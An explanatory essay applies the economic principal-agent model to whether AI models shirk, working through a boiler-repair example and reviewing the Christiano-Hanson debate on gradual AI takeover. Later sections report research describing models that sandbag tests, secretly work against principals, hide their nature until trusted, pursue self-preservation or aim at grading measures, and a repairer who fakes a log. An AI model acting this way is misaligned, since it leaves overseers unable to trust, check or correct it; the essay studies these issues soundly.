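# When an AI model can be said to shirk: the principal-agent model applied to AI systems

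## What shirking means in economics

In economics, an agent shirks when it puts in less effort than its principal wants, because effort is a burden to the agent and the shortfall is hard to see. The principal is the person or organization that wants the work done, and the agent is whoever does it. Economists use this principal-agent model to study employment, insurance, legal work and the running of companies.

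People have begun to say that AI systems shirk, too. Language models sometimes stop a task early, skim a file or skip a check, and their users call them lazy. Some say this is only a figure of speech, because a model has no leisure, wage or fatigue and so gains nothing from doing less. Others reply that training can produce the same behaviour without any of those things if it rewards using fewer resources, or rewards only what somebody checks.

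### Hidden action

Suppose a householder hires a repairer to service her boiler before the winter. She is at work, so she can't see whether he takes it apart and tests every piece or gives it a quick look and leaves. Months later she knows whether the boiler got through the cold, but that depends partly on luck, since a boiler in good order can fail in January and a neglected one can run until spring. Economists call the repairer's choice a hidden action. Because the householder can't observe it, she can't pay for it directly, and the resulting problem is called moral hazard. The same problem arises in insurance. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2016) gives the example of drivers with full car insurance, who may become more careless, which is a reason for policies to leave part of each loss with the driver.

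Adam Smith doubted in 1776 that company directors would watch over other people's money with the "anxious vigilance" that partners give their own. The modern theory took shape in the 1970s. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz wrote in 1972 about shirking in teams, where several people produce something together. In their model of the firm, one party has a contract with every team member, can renegotiate each contract separately, and keeps what is left after paying everyone. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, thought the focus on teams too narrow. They defined an agency relationship as a contract in which one or more people engage another person to perform a service and give that person some authority to make decisions. The costs they identified are what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees, and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions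 still differ from those that would be best for the principal.

Much of the mathematics goes back to James Mirrlees. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) extended his model. It treats effort as a productive input with "direct disutility for the agent", and one of its examples is a machine repairman whose effort determines how long the machine can be expected to run. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), Bengt Holmström's lecture for the 2016 economics prize, sets out the model in its general form. The agent chooses an effort *e*, and effort and luck together produce a result *x*. The principal pays *s*(*x*), an amount that can depend on the result but not on the effort. The agent ends up with *u*(*s*(*x*)) − *c*(*e*), the value to him of his pay minus the cost to him of his effort, and the principal keeps *x* − *s*(*x*). The contract must make the agent prefer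 the effort the principal wants to every other level, and prefer taking the job to turning it down.

### One contract in numbers

Suppose a boiler that survives the winter is worth 200 to the householder, and one that fails is worth nothing. A thorough service costs the repairer 20, including his time and trouble, and gives the boiler a 0.8 chance of surviving. A quick look costs him nothing and gives it a 0.5 chance. The householder pays the ordinary call-out charge either way, so we leave it out of the calculations. We also assume that both of them care only about average payoffs, not risk.

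The thorough service yields the two of them a combined 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140, against 0.5 × 200 = 100 for the quick look. If the householder could watch him work, she would offer him 20 on condition that he did the thorough service. He would be no worse off, and she would keep the 140.

She can't watch, though. If she pays him a flat 20, he takes the quick look and pockets the money, which leaves her with 80. She would do better to offer nothing extra and put up with the quick look. Her remaining option is to pay by result, with a bonus *b* if the boiler survives. The repairer prefers the thorough service only if

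0.8*b* − 20 ≥ 0.5*b*

which means 0.3*b* ≥ 20, or a bonus of at least 20/0.3, about 67. He collects it eight times in ten, so on average she pays him about 53. Take off the 20 that the work cost him and he is left with about 33 more than the least he would have accepted. This surplus is his agency rent. It equals what he could have had by shirking, since a quick look would earn him the same bonus half the time, and she has to match that to make the thorough service worth his while.

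Ray (2012) derives the general rule in *Microeconomics 2*. Write *c* for the effort cost, and *p* and *q* for the chances of success with and without effort. The bonus must be at least *c*/(*p* − *q*), and at that minimum the rent is *qc*/(*p* − *q*). The rent grows with the cost of effort and with *q*, the chance that a shirker succeeds anyway. If a boiler never survived after a quick look, *q* would be zero, a surviving boiler would prove that the repairer had done the work, and there would be no rent.

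The rent depends both on hidden effort and on the assumption that his pay can't fall below zero. Without that floor, the householder could pay him 33 when the boiler survives and charge him 33 when it fails. The gap between success and failure would still be 67, so he would still do the work, but his average pay would fall to 20 and his rent to zero. Economists call the floor on pay limited liability, and in practice it often exists because the agent has no savings from which to pay a penalty.

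Better information also reduces the rent. Suppose the boiler logs how long its casing was open, and the log looks right after nine in ten thorough services but only three in ten quick looks, whether or not the boiler later fails. The householder now pays a bonus only if the boiler survives and the log looks right. The chance of both is 0.72 with effort and 0.15 without. A bonus of 20/0.57, about 35, is therefore enough, and the rent drops from 33 to about 5, even though the log is wrong fairly often. More generally, under what Holmström calls the informativeness principle, an extra signal has value exactly when it adds information about what the agent did that the outcome doesn't already provide.

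| Arrangement | What the repairer does | Householder's average gain | Repairer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort visible, 20 for a thorough service | Thorough service | 140 | 0 |
| Effort hidden, flat 20 | Quick look | 80 | 20 |
| Effort hidden, no extra pay | Quick look | 100 | 0 |
| Effort hidden, bonus of 67 | Thorough service | 107 | 33 |
| Effort hidden, 33 on survival and a charge of 33 on failure | Thorough service | 140 | 0 |
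| Effort hidden, bonus of 35 for survival and a good log | Thorough service | 135 | 5 |

The bonus of 67 is only just worth paying for the householder, who gains 107 with it and 100 without it. If a working boiler were worth 150 to her, the thorough service would add 45 on average and cost the repairer 20, so together they would still gain from it. But she would have to pay an average of 53 in bonuses to get it, which is more than the 45 it would add, so she would settle for the quick look.

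Effort rarely has only two possible levels. In a version of the model that Holmström works through in the lecture, the agent can supply any amount of effort and receives a share α of what he produces. He works until the cost of a little more effort equals his share of the extra output, *c*′(*e*) = α. The agent dislikes risk, and a bigger share exposes him to more of it, so the best share for the principal to offer is between zero and one. Even under the best contract, he therefore puts in less effort than she would choose if she could observe it.

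### If effort costs nothing

If the repairer's cost of 20 falls to zero and nothing else changes, his condition becomes 0.8*b* ≥ 0.5*b*, which every positive bonus satisfies. With no bonus, he is indifferent between the two services. The usual convention, which Holmstrom adopts in a footnote, is that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. On that convention, the householder gets thorough service without paying a bonus or a rent, even though she still can't see what he does. The same paper has a version of this result for effort on a continuous scale. If effort is costless up to some limit and impossible beyond it, the agent goes to the limit and the principal loses nothing by not watching.

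So hidden action isn't enough to produce shirking. The agent must also have some reason to avoid effort. The convention about ties is somewhat suspect here, because an agent that doesn't mind effort has no reason either to shirk or to work, and a very small incentive in one direction could decide which it does.

An agent can have a reason to shirk even if effort costs him nothing. In a variant Ray gives, shirking brings the agent a private benefit instead. Suppose the quick look leaves the repairer free for another job that pays 20. He will then do the careful work if 0.8*b* ≥ 0.5*b* + 20, so the householder needs the same bonus of 67 as before. The repairer's rent is larger, at 53, because he no longer has any cost to recover. Holmström likewise warns against taking the word "effort" literally, and adds that the agent finds the service costly "at least beyond some base level". People do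 some work without pay, and some of it gladly. The model requires a term in the agent's objective that gets worse as effort rises, at the point where the principal wants more.

People applying the model to AI can easily assume an effort cost without noticing. Heller (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Principal-Agent Problem*, applies the two-level version to an AI agent and gives high effort a cost of 1, but never explains what that cost represents in an AI system. The tutorial's agent dislikes risk, and the principal would pay it a wage of 9 if effort were visible but pays 9.64 on average when effort is hidden. Heller calls the difference an information rent, but the 0.64 is better described as compensation for risk, because the agent ends up exactly as well off as it could have been elsewhere. If the effort cost were zero, the 0.64 would disappear too. The disagreement over whether AI models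 shirk therefore depends largely on whether anything in a model's objective, or in the training that shaped it, acts as an effort cost like the repairer's 20.

### Effort in a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one, and providers charge by the token. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then commonly train it with rewards. The model makes many attempts at a task, a person, a program or another model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* traces today's reasoning models, which write out working before they answer, to OpenAI's o1 and to DeepSeek-R1, which came with details of a training recipe based on rewards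 that a program can verify. Developers can also apply a length penalty, which reduces the reward for every token used.

Many models now have an effort setting, which lets the customer indicate how much the model should reason before it answers. OpenAI's documentation lists values from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them. Lower values tend to give faster answers with fewer tokens, and higher ones fuller reasoning and better answers. Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes the same control as a trade-off between thoroughness and token use. The setting is only "soft guidance", according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service: at the low setting Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, while at high, the default, it always reasons. OpenAI's models also vary the number of tokens with the difficulty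 of the task within a single setting. The number of tokens billed therefore doesn't show the customer how many the task needed.

### Five conditions

Changing a single part of the boiler example can make it no longer a case of shirking. This gives five conditions, all of which a case of shirking must meet.

1. Capacity: the agent could have done more.
2. Wanted effort: the principal wanted more, at the price of the extra effort.
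3. Effort cost: something counts against effort, in the agent's objective or in the training that shaped it.
4. Concealment: the shortfall is hard for the principal to see.
5. Response to incentives: effort changes when checks or rewards change.

If the best this repairer can manage is a 0.5 chance of success, a boiler that fails in January is a sign of incompetence, not shirking. Users of AI often can't tell the two apart from a single bad answer. To call the answer shirking, someone has to show that the same model can do better on the same kind of task.

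Shirking requires that the missing effort was wanted, so doing less work isn't shirking when less is the right amount. If a working boiler were worth only 50, a thorough service would add 15 on average but cost 20, so a sensible householder would order the quick look. An operator who picks a low effort setting to save money has likewise ordered less work. "Price" here means what the effort itself costs to supply, not the 53 that the householder pays in bonuses, which is higher because she can't watch the work. An AI model may also have several principals who want different amounts of effort, since the developer pays for the computing, an operator builds a product on the model and a user wants the answer. Work that falls short for the user may be what the operator asked for.

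As the arithmetic showed, an agent with no effort cost has no reason to hold back. Of the five conditions, this cost is the one most in doubt for AI. It is also the hardest to establish, because nobody can infer it from the finished work.

Concealment is a matter of degree. Holmstrom points out that monitoring comes close to constant watching if it catches any shirking with some probability, regardless of how luck affects the result. The principal can make up for rare checks with heavy penalties. If the householder pays a flat 20 and inspects one visit in ten, a penalty of 200 for a skipped service is enough to offset the 20 the repairer saves by skipping it. A floor on pay rules out that penalty. This is one reason why spot checks work less well in practice than in theory, and why agents with several tasks tend to neglect the ones the principal doesn't measure.

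The remaining condition is that effort responds to incentives. In the example, the repairer switches from the quick look to the thorough service when the bonus rises from 60 to 70. In the version with a continuous scale, Holmström measures the response by 1/*c*″, which is large when the cost of additional effort rises slowly. A shortfall that no bonus or inspection can change probably has another cause, such as a habit or a misunderstanding of the job. Because the cost of effort can't be observed directly, a response to incentives is the best available evidence for it. But a repairer who does more because the householder asks him to is following an instruction, which isn't the same as responding to an incentive. Likewise, if a model reasons for longer at a higher effort setting, that shows it can do more but is little evidence of why it did less before.

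### A strict and a loose reading

On a strict reading, shirking requires an agent that has an interest of its own and chooses by it. The founding texts mostly take this for granted. Jensen and Meckling's agency relationship holds between persons, and they expect trouble because both sides try to maximise their own utility. The idea of a rent fits this reading best, since the repairer's 33 is money he can spend. If there is nobody to enjoy the surplus, it's hard to see in what sense the agent has gained it.

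On a loose reading, the agent need only behave as if it had such an interest. The arithmetic supports this much, because the required bonus is 67 whatever the 20 stands for. A deduction from a training score can then serve as the effort cost, provided that the deduction actually shaped what the model does. The two readings agree about capacity, wanted effort and concealment, but differ on the effort cost and on what counts as a response to incentives. On the strict reading, the agent must make a choice with the consequences in view, while on the loose reading it's enough that effort changes when the checks or rewards do, even if only through further training.

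Jensen and Meckling argued that a firm is not an individual, that it behaves like a market, and that people go wrong when they think of organisations "as if they were persons with motivations and intentions". Their caution about companies also bears on trained models, whose habits come out of a long process of scoring and adjustment. A person could accept that the principal-agent model predicts those habits well while declining to speak of motives at all.

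The loose reading has a drawback too, because it covers many cases. Imagine a car engine whose software cleans the exhaust fully on the test bench but only partly on the road, to save fuel. This meets all five conditions on the loose reading: the engine could clean more, the owner and the regulator want it to, the extra fuel use counts against full cleaning, the driver can't see the shortfall, and the cleaning improves whenever an inspector connects the equipment. Most people would still say that the manufacturer cheated, not the engine. Similarly, finding that an AI model meets the five conditions in this sense would describe how the model behaves and help predict when it will do so again, but would leave open whether the model or the people who set its rewards are responsible.

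## The dispute over using agency theory to judge AI risk

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about whether what economists know about agents is a reason to worry less about AI. They were mainly arguing about whether people who hand over more and more work to AI systems could lose control of their future, rather than about shirking. But their argument, and the review of the economic literature that followed it, tested how much of the principal-agent model still holds when the agent is a machine.

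### The exchange

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a gradual failure in two parts. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly, and does less for the goals they care about. A campaigner can learn by trial and error which message gets Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. As AI systems take over more work, improving the measures no longer serves people's real aims. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints while giving the public a false sense of security. In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence, and these do well on whatever test people set them. Eventually so many automated systems could fail together that people could not recover.

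Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that Christiano's story didn't fit what economists had learned about agents. He distinguished agency rents from agency failure, which means getting less of what you want from an agent, whether or not the agent gains by it. He expected both to grow roughly in step with the work done, so someone who delegates twice as much loses about twice as much and still comes out ahead. To him, the story seemed to require losses that grow so much faster than the benefits that people end up worse off than before, and he knew of no support for that in the literature. Economists had found that agency gets harder when more is hidden, when results are noisier, when the parties are impatient or dislike risk, and when agents are hard to replace or can easily coordinate, but they had not found that it gets harder when agents are smarter. Their models usually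 assume an agent who reasons perfectly, and the losses still tend to be modest.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to manage the kingdom. He doubted that the child would do worse, on average, if the candidates were more capable.

Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, answered Hanson with real child monarchs. Richard III, the protector of Edward V of England, deposed the boy and then probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, was ten when his main administrator removed him after 36 days on the throne. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents under strong institutions that punish the worst abuses. Hanson's conclusion therefore holds only if institutions or rivals could also restrain powerful AI systems.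 Armstrong thought we couldn't count on that, but he left it as a separate question.

The child monarchs are weak evidence unless they are compared with adult rulers, as a commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out. If ministers overthrow adults just as often, the gap in ability isn't what makes ministers dangerous. The examples do show that agents sometimes betray their principals completely, which economists' models rarely include. Another commenter noted that Hanson had asked about the average agent, although a single disastrous one might be enough. A third said that "has not found" could simply mean that no economist had looked. A model in which every agent reasons perfectly can't show what happens as agents get smarter.

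In February 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson published a review of the principal-agent literature, for which they consulted several economists. They asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous rents. He said it didn't, and that rents of ordinary size would make AI systems richer as a group, leaving people with a smaller share of influence over the future. He compared this with the rise of China, which in his view makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Carlier and Davidson concluded that Hanson's objection didn't apply to Christiano's scenario, because economists study how much an agent can extract and not what the agent does with it later. For example, the harm done by an agent who buys a gun with his earnings and shoots the principal isn't an agency rent.

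Christiano's reply answers the complaint about the size of rents, but it makes his scenario depend on AI systems keeping what they gain. Carlier and Davidson saw that this is a difficulty, because people will switch some systems off after each use and it isn't obvious what such a system could save. Hanson said they had overstated his claim. He had argued only that anyone who thinks AI is radically different from other agents has to show why.

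### Why the findings transfer poorly

Carlier and Davidson gave several reasons for not relying on the existing models. They thought the most serious was that economists had rarely modeled a principal who reasons less well than the agent. They found only two such papers after a long search, yet in most worrying scenarios the AI is more capable than the people it works for. Takuro Yamashita, one of the economists they consulted, said such papers were rare because of the questions economists had asked.

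The boiler example gives some idea of how much the householder can gain from a repairer who is better at the job, and lose from one with a skill she hasn't thought of. Suppose an abler repairer's quick look gives the boiler a 0.6 chance of surviving the winter instead of 0.5. He would now need a bonus of 100 to do a thorough service, which isn't worth it to her, so she settles for the quick look. She gains 120 on average, more than the 107 she could get from the less able man with a bonus for survival. This is the result Hanson would expect. But suppose instead that the repairer is good at faking the boiler's log, and she doesn't know it. She offers a bonus of 35 for a surviving boiler and a good log. He takes a quick look, fakes the log and collects the bonus if the boiler survives, which it does half the time. She ends up with about 82 on average, compared with 100 if she had offered no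 bonus.

Carlier and Davidson made a similar point about an older scenario, which they linked to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk. In it, a very capable system pursues the goal people gave it in a way they never foresaw. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that is asked to reverse the acidification of the oceans and does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Most principal-agent models rule out this danger by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that a model without this assumption is easy to write down, but that few economists bother because its conclusion follows so directly. Hanson answered that the model of supply and demand is also simple, and still useful. That is fair, but the disagreement is about whether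 designers will overlook something disastrous, and a model that assumes they will can't settle it.

Carlier and Davidson's next complaint was that the results are brittle, meaning that small changes in the assumptions can overturn them. They quoted a standard textbook's statement that economists have very few general results about what the best contract looks like. Hanson thought one could say this of any theory. Brittleness does weaken his expectation that rents from AI will be modest, since that is a claim about size. It is less of a problem when the models are used to see what makes rents larger or smaller, as Carlier and Davidson themselves used them. They expected rents to rise as AI systems take on work that is harder to monitor, and competition to hold rents down because AI systems are easy to copy.

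They also thought rents too narrow a measure of what can go wrong, which is true even in ordinary cases. When the working boiler was worth only 150, the repairer earned no rent, but he and the householder still missed out on a joint gain of 25. Hanson's term "agency failure" already covers that loss, so the objection applies to anyone who measures the problem by rents alone. It is also relevant to complaints about lazy AI models, because a user loses something when a model only skims their file, even if nobody gains.

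Most of the principal-agent models also assume that somebody will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson accepted that this assumption fails if AI systems become too powerful to punish. Otherwise, they expected people to notice when they couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems and to stop using those systems. One commenter found this debatable, with good reason, since moral hazard arises from people not noticing. Another said that "contract" was only a metaphor here and that the contract enforces itself, because people set a system's motives directly. This is partly true of today's models, since a developer can adjust a model during training without going to court, but training can correct only what the scoring detects.

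The last assumption Carlier and Davidson list is that agents work for pay. They expected AI systems to work for people by default, without a wage, and thought this would change little, because an economic modeler could replace the wage with some other resource the AI cares about, such as computing power. For shirking, though, this may be the most serious difference. The substitution assumes that the AI cares about some resource, which is part of what people dispute. Rent is also measured from the least the agent would have accepted, and a language model has no obvious minimum because it doesn't decide whether anyone runs it.

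### Whether poor monitoring creates rents

The review originally said that agents will get some rents whenever interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect. A reader, Wei Dai, asked why, since competing agents ought to bid against one another until no rent is left. He also pointed to a lecture describing a model in which interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect, but the agent gets no rent because the principal can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

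Carlier and Davidson changed "will" to "could". They explained that a principal who could see everything would write a penalty for shirking into the contract, and that only something close to perfect competition would eliminate rents. Dai replied that he still knew of no model in which poor monitoring leads to rents unless the agent has some other advantage.

He was right that the repairer's rent of 33 depended on the floor on the repairer's pay as well as on hidden effort. Competition doesn't remove this rent, though both sides thought it would. If a rival offers to do the job for a bonus of 50, the householder should turn him down, because at that price the rival would do better with a quick look. The rival could compete by paying her for the job in advance, but the floor on pay rules that out.

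It is far from clear that a language model earns rents in this sense. A repairer with no savings can't pay a penalty, but a developer can subtract as many points as it likes from a model's training score.

### What other authors keep

Most other work that applies agency theory to AI uses less of the theory than Hanson did. It keeps the idea that principals and agents have different goals and information, but leaves out the contract that pays for effort.

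Some of this work is older than Christiano's scenario. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019), condensed from a longer 2018 paper, compares AI training to writing a contract. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive and courts can't verify some of what matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions, the rules that score a system's behaviour, are faulty for similar reasons. Designers overlook side effects, decide that more work on the rule isn't worth the effort, or want something that no known method can teach. Law and custom fill many of the gaps in human contracts, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would like AI systems to be able to draw on them in the same way. A faulty reward function is a problem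 even if the system doesn't mind working and puts all its resources into getting a high score.

They also borrow a result from economics about agents with several tasks. A strong reward for an easily measured task can draw effort away from the others, so the principal may do better to weaken that reward. The first part of Christiano's scenario is based on the same worry. The result requires effort to be scarce, but the agent needn't dislike effort. A model with a fixed number of tokens has to divide them among the parts of its job. It may use them all and still neglect a part that nobody scores, and a person who cared about that part may well call the model lazy. The later paper *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) keeps the comparison with incomplete contracts but suggests that designers could remove an AI agent's incentive to shirk.

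Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, treat a language model as a consultant that has its own information and, because of its training, acts as though it had preferences. These preferences concern only its conversation with the user, not what happens afterwards, and nobody can change them by paying it. In their model, the user bears the cost of conversation. In one example, a user has to choose between two styles for an email. The right style adds 5 to her payoff and the wrong one subtracts 10. Thinking hard guarantees the right choice but subtracts 4, while asking an AI that is right nine times in ten subtracts 1. Thinking gives her 1 and asking gives her 2.5 on average, so she asks, and on average one email in ten goes out in the wrong style. The work is worse than if she had thought hard, but nobody has shirked, because the AI reported all it knew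 and the user chose the option with the higher average payoff.

Immorlica and colleagues' examples of conflict don't involve missing effort either. People often score an AI on how helpful its advice seems at the time. An AI that scores well may dwell so much on a product's surprising features that a rational user gains nothing from consulting it, even though everything it tells her is true. In another example, the AI's payoff includes a penalty that the designer chooses to steer it away from bad results. If the designer made that penalty grow with the length of the document the AI produces, the AI would have an effort cost. Immorlica and colleagues don't consider this version, but their model allows it.

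In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt examines which remedies for human agency problems would work on AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Bonuses and fines work on people because people are self-interested, but Kolt calls self-interest "arguably absent" in AI agents. Designers might be able to build it in, but a system that cared about its own money would have the same conflicts of interest that agency law tries to control. Kolt adds that many failures come from a lack of competence rather than a lack of motivation, as when a customer service agent misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation. Monitoring is hard because AI agents may work faster and in greater numbers than people can follow, and close human supervision defeats the purpose of using them. Other AI agents could monitor them, but they can fail in the same ways.

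Kolt's argument about incentives is stronger for a finished system than for one in training, where a score can change behaviour even if the system has no interest in money. Kolt also says that AI agents are in some ways easier to monitor than human agents, because they can keep detailed records of everything they do and researchers can run experiments on them that they could never run on employees. How well an AI agent's shortfall stays hidden therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone uses these records and experiments.

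In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) study systems in which one model divides a job among several others. The supervising model doesn't see everything the others have read or done, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and there would be little point in delegating if it had to check every step. Rauba and colleagues accept that this missing information does no harm while all the models have the same goals and report truthfully. To introduce the theory, they use a goldmine worker for whom working hard costs 10 and raises the chance of a big find from one third to two thirds. They put the necessary bonus at 100, although for a worker who doesn't mind risk the usual rule gives 10 ÷ 1/3, or 30.

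This cost of 10 has no counterpart when they turn to AI. The conflict there comes from goals such as self-preservation, and their evidence is mainly tests in which models faced replacement or some other conflict with their instructions. Their example of moral hazard is a model that secretly works against its principal. They also discuss adverse selection, in which information about the agent is hidden before the contract begins, and give the example of a model that hides what it is like until people trust it. Another of their examples is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to influence what people do with the result. Such a model holds back like a shirker, but would do so even if effort had no cost. When Rauba and colleagues call for ways to make AI agents take "costly actions", they don't explain what the cost to the agent would be.

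The philosopher Travis LaCroix holds that either conflicting goals or unequal information is enough to create an agency problem, while others treat both as necessary. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, classifies failures by whether they come from the system's objectives, from what people can know about it, or from conflicts among its principals. On this account, an AI system has no values of its own, but its objective will differ from people's because they can't specify one completely. The main example is predictive policing software, which is meant to reduce crime. The software does all the work asked of it, but it learns from arrest records, which depend on where the police have been. It sends more officers to the same districts, they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the forecast.

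LaCroix's claim that unequal information is enough to create an agency problem depends on defining agency problems broadly. If the repairer wants exactly what the householder wants and has the skill to do it, she loses nothing by not watching him unless he makes a mistake or misunderstands the job. Counting such cases as agency problems is reasonable when the subject is how to govern AI, but they aren't shirking. Considering several principals is more directly useful for judging shirking, since they may want different amounts of effort.

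| Work | What causes the trouble | Does the agent need an effort cost? | Role of differing aims and unequal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield | A reward function with gaps | No, though the result about several tasks needs effort to be scarce | Differing aims are enough; hidden information can add to the problem |
| Immorlica and colleagues | Preferences about the conversation, not its consequences | No; the user bears the cost of talking | Both present in the examples of conflict |
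| Kolt | Hidden conduct, unclear authority, divided loyalty or lack of competence | No | Both matter, but incompetence can do harm without differing aims |
| Rauba and colleagues | Goals such as self-preservation | Only in the goldmine illustration | Both needed |
| LaCroix | Faulty objectives, unequal information or conflicting principals | No | Either is enough |

An agency problem can involve too much effort. Suppose the repairer services the boiler thoroughly, then spends another hour fitting a part it doesn't need because the supplier pays him a commission. The householder can't tell that the part is unnecessary. The repairer has put his own interest before hers, but he has done more work than she wanted. A language model could learn a similar habit if the people who score its answers prefer ones that look thorough. So evidence that a model conceals things or pursues the wrong goal doesn't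 by itself show that it shirks. Most of the problems these authors describe would remain even if effort were no burden to a model.

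## The argument that work costs a model nothing

Larry Wall, who created the programming language Perl, named laziness, partly as a joke, as one of the three virtues of a programmer. A programmer who is lazy in Wall's sense thinks hard about a design today so that nobody has to struggle with it later. In *The peril of laziness lost*, Bryan Cantrill (2026), a software engineer at the computer maker Oxide, takes the idea seriously and says he believes that large language models (LLMs) lack this virtue. "Work costs nothing to an LLM", he writes, so a model left to itself will make systems "larger, not better".

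His main example is Garry Tan, a technology investor who boasted of producing 37,000 lines of code a day with AI. At that rate, Tan would take less than two days to match the length of DTrace, a well-known tool for diagnosing faults in running software, which has about 60,000 lines. A software engineer called Gregorein examined Tan's website and found that loading it once downloaded several sets of testing code, a sample application, a text editor and eight versions of the same logo, one of which was an empty file.

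Laziness of this kind isn't shirking, since the lazy programmer does more work now to avoid work later. But it depends on the same effort cost. Suppose six hours of design save ten hours of repairs. If each hour has an effort cost of *c*, doing the design first saves 4*c*, which is zero if *c* is zero. So if Cantrill is right that a model's effort cost is zero, a model has no reason to economise or to shirk.

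### The premises

*Principal and agent*, a blog post by Brief, a company that sells software for use with coding agents, applies the economic model and concludes that a coding agent "does not shirk". According to the post, the agent works as hard at three in the morning as at any other time, and as hard on a dull job as on an interesting one. The post attributes failures to the agent not knowing enough about the customer's business, which is the problem Brief's product addresses. It makes one exception, for agents that aim at the measure used to grade them instead of the result the customer wanted.

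The full argument has five premises, each of which removes something that makes effort costly for a person.

A model doesn't get tired. A repairer may find his tenth boiler of the day harder than his first, but a language model does much the same calculation for each token, and its weights don't change while it works. The AI safety researcher Alex Mallen does note in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* that models "kind of fall apart in very long contexts" and that their errors often accumulate. This limits what they can do, but it doesn't give them a reason to do less than they can.

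A model also has no leisure to protect. When it finishes early it stops running, so it doesn't gain a free afternoon as a repairer would. Nor does it get any rest from waiting, because it computes nothing while it waits. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave AI agents 222 tasks and told them how long to work on each, from about a minute to 60 hours. In 14 of the 158 runs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that could be classified, the model appeared to finish the task and then issued a command to wait. Although this resembles an employee taking a rest, the wait brought the run closer to the length the user had asked for. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that models learn to control their running time from training that emphasises such requests. If so, waiting may just be an easy way to comply.

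The third premise is that a model earns no wage. Customers pay the provider, not the model. A training score isn't a wage either, because the model can't save it or exchange it for anything.

A model also has no use of its own for time saved on a task, unlike the repairer in Ray's variant of the economic model, who has a second job to get to. When a model cuts a task short, the provider may use the same computers to serve another customer, but any gain from that goes to the provider.

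Finally, somebody else pays for the model's computing, as an insurer pays for a fully insured driver's accidents. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) makes a related point about programs that learn from rewards, using the example of a program that runs a solar panel station and uses some of the power the panels gather. The program will learn when acting is worth the power only if its reward accounts for the power it uses.

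These premises are plausible, but the argument works by elimination. It rules out the most familiar sources of effort cost in people, and there could be others. A designer can easily add one, as the solar panel program shows.

### Too much work

If effort costs a model nothing, the model is indifferent to how much it does, so zero cost alone doesn't predict that it will do too much rather than too little. For it to do too much, something must also favour doing more, such as a user who counts lines of code or scorers who prefer answers that look thorough.

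Programmers do report that agents produce more than they were asked for. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke describes asking an agent to sort the pages of a wiki by topic. The standard method finds clusters of related pages. Agents usually add a second, cruder method that nobody requested, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, in case the first one fails. A careless user may not notice which of the two is running.

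AgentTime is a more systematic test, with mixed results. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 three different time requests for each task. On the shortest requests, it ran over in 79 percent of cases, typically taking 1.8 times as long as asked. It once spent 15 minutes on a chemistry question when asked to spend 75 seconds. But on the longest requests, it stopped early in 89 percent of cases, typically after less than a third of the requested time. When they asked for sixteen times as long on the same task, it worked only about twice as long. They concluded that Fable mostly takes as long as the task needs, whatever the user requests.

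Stopping early usually did no harm. On 62 percent of tasks, Fable scored the same when asked to work for the longest time as for the shortest, so working longer might have been a waste. But on one desktop computer task, it stopped with a score of 36 percent when asked to work for 15 minutes and reached 100 percent when asked to work for an hour. Each run happened only once, so some of that difference could be chance.

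People have complained on and off since 2023 that ChatGPT is lazy (Fortune, 2026), which is the opposite of the predicted overproduction. Someone who holds that work costs a model nothing can attribute the apparent laziness to a lack of skill or a misunderstanding of the job. That may often be correct, but each case needs checking.

Both complaints can also be true of the same piece of work. Effort here means work that would improve the result, and extra lines of code often don't. Tan's website had eight logos, but apparently no human or machine had checked whether all eight contained a picture. Goedecke's fallback adds code and makes it harder to see whether the main method works. A model can produce far too much text and still skip the check the user cared about, so a large output is weak evidence that it didn't shirk.

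### A cost in the training

The main reply to the no-incentive argument is that a model's cost of effort may come from its training. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that it is a mistake to think of reward as something a trained system wants. Reward instead "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded behaviour.

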